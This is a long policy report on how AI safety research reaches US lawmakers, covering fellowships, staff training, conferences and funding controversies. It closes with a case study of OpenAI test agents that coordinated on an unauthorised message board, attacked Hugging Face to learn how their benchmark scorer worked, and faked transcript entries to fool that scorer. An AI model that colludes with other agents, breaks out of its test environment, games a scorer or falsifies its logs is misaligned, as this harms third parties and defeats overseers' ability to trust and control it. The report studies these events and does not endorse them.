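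Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the federal personnel office. None of the four is an AI researcher, judging by the biographies in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Trump put the force in charge of the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Scientists are not on that list, so a non-profit evaluator would probably have to approach the force as a public interest group.

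The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the proper federal role, according to *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) from STL.News, a small outlet that relays Reuters. The report would be due on 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement, although Trump's own post set no deadline. The force will also examine how people report AI breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better under existing law. Anyone who wants an early-warning system should send the force a short proposal before that date, ideally one that extends the Treasury's clearinghouse and needs no new legislation.

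Cairncross is leaving as National Cyber Director, and the administration has reportedly chosen Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. The source is *Pentagon Official Kirsten Davies Named New US National Cyber Director*, in which Al-Ahed News, a partisan Lebanese outlet, relays Axios. The Senate must still confirm her. A researcher who wants CAISI to publish again could suggest that Budd's office, or any senator on the committee that questions Davies, ask her whether she would lift the restriction.

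## Fellowships, staff training and conferences that connect the two groups

Some programmes bring technical knowledge into government without relying on researchers to write briefs or get meetings. Fellowships pay technical experts to work in a government office for months or years, training courses teach the staff already there, and conferences bring researchers and policymakers together for a day or two. Fellowships cost the most per person, but fellows are still in the office when a bill changes at short notice.

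### Placing experts in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, places experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In a job advertisement, it reported more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in 2026, its largest cohort so far.

TechCongress, founded by former House aide Travis Moore, places technologists only in Congress. *Trading startups for statutes*, a February 2026 Roll Call column, puts the program's total at 140 fellows. The total was 123 in mid-2025, according to TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*, so the 2026 cohort probably had about 17 fellows.

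The Horizon terms in the table are for 2027 and come from its call for applications, which Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints. Most of the TechCongress terms come from its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, and the 2026 stipends come from its *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*.

| | Horizon Fellowship | TechCongress |
|---|---|---|
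| Where fellows work | Congress, agencies, think tanks | Congress |
| Length | 6 months for junior fellows; 12 months for others, with a possible second term | About 11 months early-career, 13 months mid-career |
| Annual pay | $78,000 junior, $130,000 standard, $190,000 or more senior | $73,500 early-career, $96,720 mid-career |
| 2026 cohort | 35 | About 17 |
| Funders | Mostly foundations and donor funds | Foundations, with no corporate money |
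| Afterwards | Over 90% in policy or government jobs | About a third in government |

The pay gap can be larger than the table suggests, because the programmes define their levels differently. Horizon normally treats anyone with a doctorate as at least a standard fellow. TechCongress counts graduate study as experience and puts people with two to six years in its early-career group. A researcher who has just finished a five-year doctorate would therefore earn $130,000 at Horizon and the equivalent of $73,500 a year at TechCongress.

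Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that paying too much could attract people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. Horizon's standard salary was then $105,000 and has since risen by almost a quarter.

Horizon and TechCongress count fellows' later jobs differently. Horizon includes anyone with a full-time job in "policy and government", while TechCongress's figure of one third includes only people in Congress or the executive branch. Another third of TechCongress fellows go to think tanks or civil society groups, and the rest take policy-related jobs in industry, so nearly all of them stay in policy if it is defined broadly enough. By the strictest measure, 30 of the first 123 TechCongress fellows became full-time congressional staff.

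Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, found that everyone who had finished Horizon's fellowship at the time was still in policy or public service. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the fellowship's effect on their careers. Many applicants presumably want a policy career already, so a high retention rate does not show that the fellowship is why they stayed.

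Neither programme assigns fellows to an office. Horizon fellows train part-time from January to March and look for a host in April and May. TechCongress fellows spend three weeks learning how Congress works and visiting universities, civil society groups and companies, then have three weeks to interview with offices. The January 2027 class will choose offices in the first weeks of a new Congress.

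Some AI safety researchers will not be suitable for TechCongress. It accepts only US citizens and people eligible for DACA, a programme for immigrants who arrived as children. Moore also sees it as a warning sign if an applicant wants to work only on AI. Horizon is more open to specialists, though its junior fellows can go only to think tanks. In 2026 it recruited experienced people for a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which Opportunity Desk describes as full-time work on AI security in executive branch offices.

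#### The AAAS and the Federation of American Scientists

For about 50 years, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has paid scientists to work in government. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reports that AAAS placed more than 270 people from all fields in Congress and federal agencies in 2023. That autumn it added six AI specialists on year-long fellowships. *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (Akin Gump, 2023) lists their hosts as the Senate Banking Committee and the offices of three Democratic and two Republican senators.

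Kiri Wagstaff, one of the six, says there were only 36 AAAS congressional fellows for about 90 openings. This shortage is strong evidence that offices want technical help when someone else pays for it, but weaker evidence that they would pay for it themselves.

The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 AI safety fellows develop policy proposals, such as the memo on independent assessors for Executive Order 14409, rather than working in government offices. More than 3,700 people applied to the wider Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship, which also covers other subjects. Anyone can read and criticise a published memo, while a Senate fellow's advice usually stays private. But a memo writer has to find an office willing to use the proposal, unlike a Senate fellow, who already works in one.

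### What a technical adviser does

Wagstaff spent nearly 20 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where she worked on machine learning for space exploration and on Mars rover operations. She had a video interview on 15 August 2023, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August to become an AI adviser to Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat.

In *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2025) describes analysing AI bills, meeting companies and constituents, and training colleagues to use AI. Although she was hired to advise on AI, she also had to cover NASA, commercial space and aviation.

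She had written research papers but never a bill. She gave Kelly a list of ideas, and one that went forward was a national campaign to teach people what AI can and cannot do, similar to existing campaigns on personal finance. She then looked for a Republican to lead the bill with him, ideally someone on the Commerce Committee. The objections she lists were all unrelated to the technology: one office pointed out that Kelly was not on that committee, another was busy with a different AI topic, and a third asked whether the bill could cost nothing.

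Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota agreed to join, and the two senators introduced the Consumers LEARN AI Act on 30 July 2024. It did not pass before that Congress ended. In May 2025 four senators reintroduced a version combined with a similar bill. The new text dropped the national strategy and provided no money, and as of July the Commerce Committee had not yet acted on it.

An expert's year of work had helped produce a public education bill that was still far from becoming law. TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely get a bill passed during the fellowship and that it judges success more by what they learn.

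In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) found that Congress was mostly research, negotiation and hard work by people who wanted to get things right, which was very different from the scandals and sound bites in the news. She now advises researchers to write a one-page brief and, if possible, deliver it in person. She also encourages them to answer government consultations, noting that the White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan but only 350 on its plan for AI research and development. A technical group's comment would probably have stood out more in the smaller consultation.

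Serena Booth, a computer scientist from the same cohort, worked for the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, she says many people wrongly believe AI is unregulated. She points to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which requires lenders to explain decisions such as refusing a loan. Booth thinks this effectively prevents lenders from relying on deep learning, a type of AI whose reasoning is hard to trace. Some lenders would dispute that, because they use methods that estimate which factors led to a decision.

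She also identified a gap that someone who knew only about AI models could easily miss. Banks buy cloud computing and AI models from technology companies. Five of the seven federal financial regulators can examine and regulate these suppliers, but the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage finance, cannot. Booth wants Congress to give it that power, which would be a much smaller change than a general AI law.

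Her time in the Senate also changed her academic work. Now at Brown University, she studies how to govern AI systems as well as how to understand their behaviour. She was the main teacher at its summer school on AI policy, which gave 20 graduate students a week of classes and then took them to Washington to meet members of Congress and agency officials (Watson School, Brown University, *AI Policy Summer School seeks to build pipeline of AI experts*).

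TechCongress published an account by Anna Nickelson, a fellow who spent most of her time on committee work. She condensed background material to a few pages and wrote questions that her senator could get through in five minutes. When the senator was the senior minority member of the subcommittee holding a hearing, she also helped interview, choose and prepare the minority's witness. A researcher who wants to testify may therefore have to convince a fellow first.

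Other researchers can benefit from these placements, because a fellow may be the person in an office best able to judge a technical result. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists what each 2026 fellow covered. Yalini Prabhakaran handled AI, copyright and other intellectual property, competition and surveillance for the Democratic staff of the House Judiciary Committee. Stephen Duraiswamy, who worked for Representative Matt Van Epps of Tennessee, covered subjects from cybersecurity to education. A researcher with a finding about AI and surveillance could reasonably start with Prabhakaran. Most fellows move on, so researchers need to update their contacts every year.

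### Teaching the staff who are already there

Training existing staff avoids some of that turnover. The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship trains mid-career staff from Congress and the administration rather than placing outsiders in government. According to Transformer, the foundation also co-sponsors the AI Policy Leadership Network, which offers more senior policymakers dinners, sessions with experts and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

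These programmes reach Republican staff whom a university or safety group might struggle to attract, so they could help with the shortage of technical talent on the right described by Samuel Hammond, the foundation's director of AI policy. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI runs a yearly boot camp for congressional staff.

A short course can realistically aim to teach staff which questions to ask and which answers to distrust, but it will not teach them to evaluate a frontier model. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol would make a good exercise. Staff could score the same test runs twice, counting cheating first as failure and then as success, and see how the result changes.

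AI companies and their lobbyists also educate staff, and can pay for their travel. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that an industry non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, where they met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Some of the aides worked for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force.

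Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) describes another organisation, the Innovative Future Collective, which has ties to lobbyists for OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The collective paid for House and Senate aides to visit technology companies and defence contractors in London and several American cities.

Such trips can be informative, since companies know a great deal about their own systems, but aides may hear about regulation mainly from the companies that want less of it. TechCongress deals with this by including academics and civil society groups in its orientation as well as companies. A safety organisation could offer to join someone else's trip, which would cost far less than starting its own. Staff must disclose privately funded trips, so organisers' names are easy to find.

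### FAR.AI's conferences

FAR.AI has held two Washington conferences called Technical Innovations for AI Policy, both with the Foundation for American Innovation, the Center for a New American Security and RAND. These partners probably helped attract people who would not have attended an event run by an AI safety group alone.

The first took place on 31 May and 1 June 2025. FAR.AI paid for it from its general funds and gifts from Nevin Freeman and Brandon Goldman. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* (2025) describes an event for researchers and engineers, especially hardware specialists, and for policymakers who wanted to learn more. The programme covered chip exports, ways to verify AI agreements, data centre security, energy and model evaluations, and left substantial time for people to meet.

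More than 150 people attended the conference, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025). Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind argued that developers should plan as if their AI systems will work against them, and proposed using trusted models to monitor untrusted ones. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, presented the RAISE Act, his bill to require safety plans and outside audits from large AI companies.

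Over 200 people attended the second conference, in March 2026. The first had been on a weekend, while the second was on a Monday and Tuesday, which may have made it easier for government staff to attend as part of their jobs.

*Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* shows how much the talks differed in what they offered a policy office. Patricia Paskov of RAND presented early results on how AI agents influence each other. Approvals of rule-breaking requests rose from 5% to 11% when she prompted an agent to use coercion, and to 14% when she prompted it to use persuasion. These results could justify funding tests of groups of agents but would be a weak basis for a law. Dominic Rizzo of the hardware company zeroRISC proposed protecting chip makers from some legal liability if they follow government-backed security practices. Congress could vote on that proposal, although it would encourage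 hardware that his company works on.

FAR.AI's accounts do not report any change in a bill or agency policy from either conference. At the first conference, Representative Bill Foster called for location checks on advanced chips, and by the second, the Chip Security Act had cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee almost unanimously. But Foster already supported the idea when he spoke in 2025, so the sequence is not evidence that the conference helped.

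The 2025 rules also make results hard to trace. Participants could use what they heard but could not reveal who had said it, unless the speaker had agreed to be on the record. FAR.AI kept the attendee list private, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 150 people worked in government or contact those who did. This privacy may have helped aides speak frankly. FAR.AI could keep it and still publish how many government staff came, and ask them a few months later whether they had used anything they learned.

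The Senate tried something similar in late 2023 with nine private AI Insight Forums. Each forum brought together more than 20 people from industry, universities, unions and other groups, according to Wagstaff, whereas a hearing usually has about three witnesses. Senators later produced a bipartisan roadmap covering research funding, elections, and testing for high-risk uses of AI.

The forums had a clearer result than either FAR.AI conference, probably because the people who organised them also wrote the roadmap. But Wagstaff said in 2026 that the country still had almost no federal AI regulation. A place at an event that Congress organises is probably worth more to a researcher than a speaking slot at a conference, but only Congress can offer it.

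### Do funders gain influence?

Placing experts in government has also drawn scrutiny over who pays them. In October 2023, a Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, examined Horizon's relationship with Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. Three senators whom the majority leader had put in charge of AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI.

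Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that the network would draw Congress's attention away from existing problems such as bias and misinformation. She also thought it might promote licensing requirements that only the biggest AI companies could meet. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to fellows working on any issue in which their funder had an interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

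Zwetsloot replied that Horizon does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on AI risk or send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it played no active part in choosing fellows and that its grant to OpenAI funded safety work and was not an investment. Moskovitz promised to give any profits from Anthropic to charity. Senator Heinrich's office said that the senator made the decisions and that senior staff supervised his fellow.

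Horizon's answer about screening does not entirely settle the matter. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, although it did not expect any particular worldview. A programme that attracts people with similar priorities does not need to give them instructions. However, the Politico article shows only that the fellows had access, which makes influence possible but does not prove it. The article does not identify any bill that a fellow altered to suit a funder.

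Horizon's website listed many of the placements, so Lazzaro (2023), summarising the article for Fortune, went too far in calling the influence covert. But a senator might not have known where Horizon's money came from. David Skaggs, a former congressman who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure, which Horizon could provide without dropping any funder.

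#### Money from AI companies

Two months later, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had together provided about 35% of the money for the AAAS's six AI fellows. The rest came from foundations, non-profits and individuals, including $150,000 from Horizon. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI, had suggested the programme and helped to raise money for it. Stretton compared the companies' funding to large banks paying for staff on a congressional banking committee.

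The AAAS replied that the companies could not influence who became a fellow or which office took them. Mundie argued that lawmakers should hear from people who actually work on AI. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, whose office hosted one of the fellows, said offices needed fellows because Congress gives itself too little money for staff.

Technology companies paid part of the cost of Booth's cohort, yet after the fellowship she argued for giving a regulator more power over technology companies that supply the mortgage industry. This is a small piece of evidence against the simplest version of the criticism. It doesn't show what the other five fellows did, and influence can be subtler than a fellow defending a donor. For example, a fellow who hopes to work in the technology industry later may avoid proposing anything too unpopular with it.

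#### Export controls

Horizon has also faced criticism from the right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* looks at its connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and often treats advanced AI as a catastrophic risk. Many effective altruists favour limits on selling advanced chips to China. Horizon said in its profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee that she had supported export controls. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted another fellow and introduced a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones.

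Banks's office did not say whether its fellow had worked on the bill. Many Republicans who worry about China already supported such controls, so he had other reasons to introduce it. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Someone close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows were sceptical of export controls.

The two main criticisms of Horizon are hard to reconcile. In 2023, critics feared that its fellows would help leading AI companies by supporting licensing. In 2025, critics said the fellows had helped to restrict chip sales, which would hurt Nvidia. Both could be true, since a funder may favour one company and not another. Another possible explanation for both criticisms is that fellows worked on whatever their host offices already cared about.

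#### How much one donor should give

TechCongress has stricter funding rules than Horizon. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman paid for its start, but TechCongress now refuses corporate money and caps each funder at 20% of its budget. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon rejects donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Horizon's policy depends on judging donors' motives correctly, whereas anyone with TechCongress's accounts can check the 20% limit.

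Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million (about 39%). Another $14 million came through two organisations that pass on money for other donors, so the original sources are harder to identify. Horizon may spend a grant over several years, so a direct comparison with TechCongress's annual limit is imprecise.

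Coefficient Giving has funded Horizon as well as the AI safety research groups Redwood Research and FAR.AI. If a fellow whose salary it helps to pay shares a finding from one of those groups, a congressional aide could mistake this for agreement between two independent experts. The finding may still be correct, but the researcher and the fellow should tell the office about the shared funder and suggest someone without that connection who could check the work.

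### Should Congress hire its own experts?

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks outside fellowships are useful but expose a weakness in Congress. He asked Transformer why Congress should rely on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself." Fellows usually leave after a year or two and take much of what they learned with them. Congress could avoid many of the conflicts of interest by paying the experts and deciding what they work on.

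Some people who run fellowships agree that Congress needs more permanent experts. Zwetsloot said government needs the knowledge in-house and that fellowships are too small to meet the demand. In 2023 Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress, but just under a third could. If that is typical, the main obstacle to keeping fellows is a shortage of permanent jobs, not a lack of interest.

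Permanent staff have drawbacks too. Someone who left an AI laboratory in 2022 would have missed much of what matters about today's models, while a new fellow can bring recent experience. Congress also cannot match the stock that AI companies offer employees. Kosar accepts that Congress will not attract people at the cutting edge, but thinks it could hire some who know far more than the average legislator. This would be enough for many decisions, since an adviser can notice that a test has too few cases without being able to build a frontier model.

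#### A new technology office, or more support for existing ones

Kosar and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation argued in 2018 for rebuilding a version of the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress stopped funding in 1995. Graves estimates that a modern equivalent would cost close to $100 million a year, roughly double the old budget adjusted for inflation. He also thinks it would have to work differently, because committees have less control over Congress than they did in the 1990s. An office that answered only to committee chairs might produce good studies that few other members used.

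Germany kept its equivalent office, which published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT came out. Such an office can therefore work faster than critics of the American one remember. But the German parliament works differently from Congress, and publishing a study quickly does not prove that politicians used it.

The cheaper option is to expand the science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The team already has staff, contacts in Congress and a process for assessing technologies, so it could grow sooner than a new office could open. But it would remain part of an agency that is losing staff and has many other responsibilities. A separate office could concentrate on technology, but Congress could close it, as it closed the last one.

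Congress could instead give committees more money for technical staff. These staff would be closer to the drafting of bills than GAO's analysts are and could help with a late amendment. But most would work for one party, and a new chair might replace them. An office with a bipartisan board would be better able to produce a study that both parties trusted.

All these options cost very little compared with total federal spending, so cost alone does not explain why Congress has done so little. Kosar points out that voters often think Congress already has too many staff. A member who votes to add more can expect criticism at the next election, while the benefits of better advice are hard to see and may come years later. Fellowships may also make it easier for Congress to delay, since an office that gets a free expert has less reason to ask for money to hire one.

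Keeping more of the existing fellows could be an easier first step. Of TechCongress's first 123 fellows, 30 became full-time congressional staff. If two-thirds had wanted to stay, that would be 82 people, or 52 more. Hiring those 52 at an illustrative $150,000 each, including overheads, would cost $7.8 million a year, less than a tenth of Graves's estimate for a new office. This would keep people who had already spent a year learning how an office works, though it would not produce independent studies for the whole of Congress.

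## A worked case: how the report on the Hugging Face attack reached Congress

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research published an independent review of the agents' behaviour on 26 August, and within three weeks politicians from both parties had referred to it in letters. The letters show which parts of the long technical report they found useful and how they described those parts.

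### What the reviewers found

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines agents working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests AI models' hacking abilities. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

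Most of this activity was an attempt to cheat on the test. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the instructions require. Agents given these targets looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

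The reviewers found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning. These entries showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the fakes they found were small tests. When agents explained why they wanted to alter the records, they always said it was to trick the automated scorer, not a person.

### What the reviewers could see

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit in late July. After the reviewers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The reviewers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

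The review describes several limits:

- OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This left out earlier message boards, which agents had used since May, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- The seven agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour, but not OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack.
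- OpenAI could remove non-public information. The reviewers said that, except where they noted it, none of the additional material it removed was important to their conclusions.
- They could not run the model responsible for about 95% of the attacking agents.
- They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Sol had also supplied about 5% of the attacking agents. It made mistakes, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

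The reviewers also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their main conclusions.

### Congress was already paying attention

Congress had started to respond a month before the review came out. Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a bill within days of OpenAI admitting that its models were responsible. It would require the largest AI companies to report incidents and be able to shut down their most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*).

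On 31 July, the Republican chair of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI about the security of testing environments and the limits of model safeguards (Ogles, 2026). On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 18 members in requesting open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026).

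The review raised people's estimates of the attack's size. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported the next day that about 700 agents had taken part, rather than one or two. It also reported that the attack lasted six days, but that is roughly how long the message board was active. The attack itself began on 11 July and was effectively over by the 13th.

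### Four letters in two weeks

Casar (2026) cited the review in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 2 September, one week after the review was published. OpenAI had referred him to it in its reply to his earlier questions. Casar repeated the figures of 1,200 and 700 agents, but objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs. He also correctly reported the dates OpenAI had imposed and the risk of errors in the AI-assisted analysis.

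Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry on 8 September. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and asked for documents about the attack. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he was responding to OpenAI's own report, published the same day as the independent review. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not done more once its staff knew the agents were out of control, a decision the reviewers had not examined.

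Hawley mentioned the review mainly to complain that the outside investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it (CyberScoop, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

The next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent OpenAI his own letter. It cites the review and a New York Times report on its restrictions (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026). Blumenthal also raised newer evidence that agents had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. He argued that the episode showed the need to require independent audits, as a bill he already supported would do.

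Ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries on 15 September. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led the letter. The signers included Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, his co-author on the FRONTIER Act. MeriTalk reports that the members used the review as evidence for stronger safeguards. They asked the House to advance bills on oversight, security and transparency, but did not insist on a particular one.

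### What was kept, simplified or lost

The table compares the review's description of the attack with later descriptions by members of Congress. It includes the November announcement of a new House caucus on AI safety.

| In the review | In Congress | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack | Casar repeats both figures, and MeriTalk gives them in its account of the House letter | Nothing important |
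| Agents wanted to alter records to fool an automated scorer | Casar: agents tried to alter logs "to avoid detection" | The reader no longer knows whom the agents wanted to fool |
| Agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group | Blumenthal: agents planned to "sacrifice" themselves as a decoy | The purpose is different |
| The quality of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope | House letter: testing protocols were "clearly risky" | The judgement rests on other evidence |
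| Hundreds of agents coordinated the attack | Caucus announcement: "an experimental OpenAI agent" attacked | The scale and the coordination are missing |

The figures reached Congress more intact than the explanations of the agents' behaviour, probably because an aide can copy a figure without understanding the test. Someone who reads that agents altered records "to avoid detection" will probably picture them hiding from their human supervisors. That would be a reason to invest in monitoring for deception, whereas if the agents were gaming a scorer, the first step might be to improve the test.

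Casar exaggerated, but his wording had some basis. A faked record can mislead a person as easily as a scorer, and the reviewers warned that they might have missed subtler fakes. MeriTalk mentions that the faking was small-scale, but its article doesn't make clear whether that caveat came from the ten House members or the reporter.

Neither Casar nor Blumenthal mentioned that many agents had impossible tasks, perhaps because it seemed too much like an excuse for OpenAI. This is one of the more practical findings in the review, because a company could check that a task is possible before assigning it to thousands of agents. The check would not make a model less willing to cheat, but it would give the model fewer reasons to try.

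The researchers' summary caused some confusion about dates. The summary thread that Greenblatt (2026) reposted under the report's title gives the period OpenAI chose as 7 to 13 July. In the full report, the period starts on 26 June, and the reviewers concentrated on the later week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the shorter period, and Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, complained of access to "a single week". Casar gave the longer period and appears to have used the full report. A research group should check its summary against the report as carefully as it checks the report against the data, because far more people will read the summary.

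The House letter made the largest inference from evidence to policy. Its signatories wrote that Congress could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting of incidents". The review partly supports them, because OpenAI chose the dates and could redact the text. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that the letter also relied on OpenAI's admission that it had not known about the attack for roughly a week.

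The reviewers praised OpenAI's cooperation as "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations, while Casar, Hawley and Blumenthal concentrated on what OpenAI had held back. When research groups are honest about limited access, they give politicians material to use against the company that granted it, and another company might decide that inviting nobody is safer. But hiding the limits would make the review much less trustworthy, and a company that refused outside investigation could also expect criticism. Mandatory access, which Blumenthal wants, would reduce this problem because the company would no longer decide whether to let reviewers in.

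### The briefing and the caucus

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, planned a private bipartisan briefing on AI's dangers for 16 September. The announced speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist; Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for limits on AI; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the three reviewers. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* says Sanders was also reportedly preparing a bill to ban developing superintelligence.

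The announcement shows who was due to speak, but not which senators came or what anyone told them, so it is not evidence that Cotra persuaded senators of anything. The briefing also cannot explain the House letter, because ten members had signed the letter by the day before the briefing took place.

On 19 November, George Whitesides of California, Moran and Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counts 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. Adding the three co-chairs makes 29 members, eight of them Republicans. The 29 members include six of the ten people who signed the September letter, but only one of the three Republicans who signed it, Obernolte.

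*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), from the office of Rep. George Whitesides, cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason for forming the caucus, but links to a Wired article for the details, not to the review. Several members had worked on AI long before July. The review may have helped keep the attack in the news, but there is no good evidence that it was necessary for the caucus to form.

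Like any caucus, this one is an informal group that cannot amend bills or issue subpoenas. But it offers researchers a useful route into Congress because it plans to have technical experts brief members after serious incidents. Lau and colleagues say it draws on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. Independent evaluators belong to none of those groups, so they should introduce themselves to the co-chairs' staff before the next incident.

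### How much was due to the review?

Several other events took place between the review's publication and the House letter. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which Blumenthal said the company had described as "less monitorable". The following week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk expressed support.

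Some of these events clearly affected Congress. Hawley quoted the Anthropic researchers' estimates in his letter and said his inquiry would cover claims about existential risk as well as the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* connects the inquiry to the reaction that followed Coxon's resignation. When Beyer joined the caucus, he cited recent cyberattacks and "growing warnings from leaders and researchers" at AI companies.

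The review's influence is clearest in what members wrote. Casar footnoted it, and the House members used it as evidence. Crediting the review with prompting them to write is much harder. Casar and Hawley already had OpenAI's account of the attack, and the House members wrote three days after Amodei's appeal, just before a recess that would last through the midterm elections. Members would probably have sent most of these letters without the review, but with less detail about how many agents took part and how they worked together.

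Two documents can use similar wording without one having influenced the other. In a personal essay republished from the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack a "major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The House letter ends by warning that Congress "may not receive another warning shot". But the phrase "warning shot" was already in circulation. Blumenthal quoted an OpenAI employee who had used it in Time magazine.

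### Trump and Johnson

President Trump rejected the case for new rules on 14 September, the day before the House letter. FedScoop reports that he called fears about AI a "hoax". According to MeriTalk, he argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that restrictions could help China. In August, however, The Next Web had reported that he wanted guardrails but worried about going too far.

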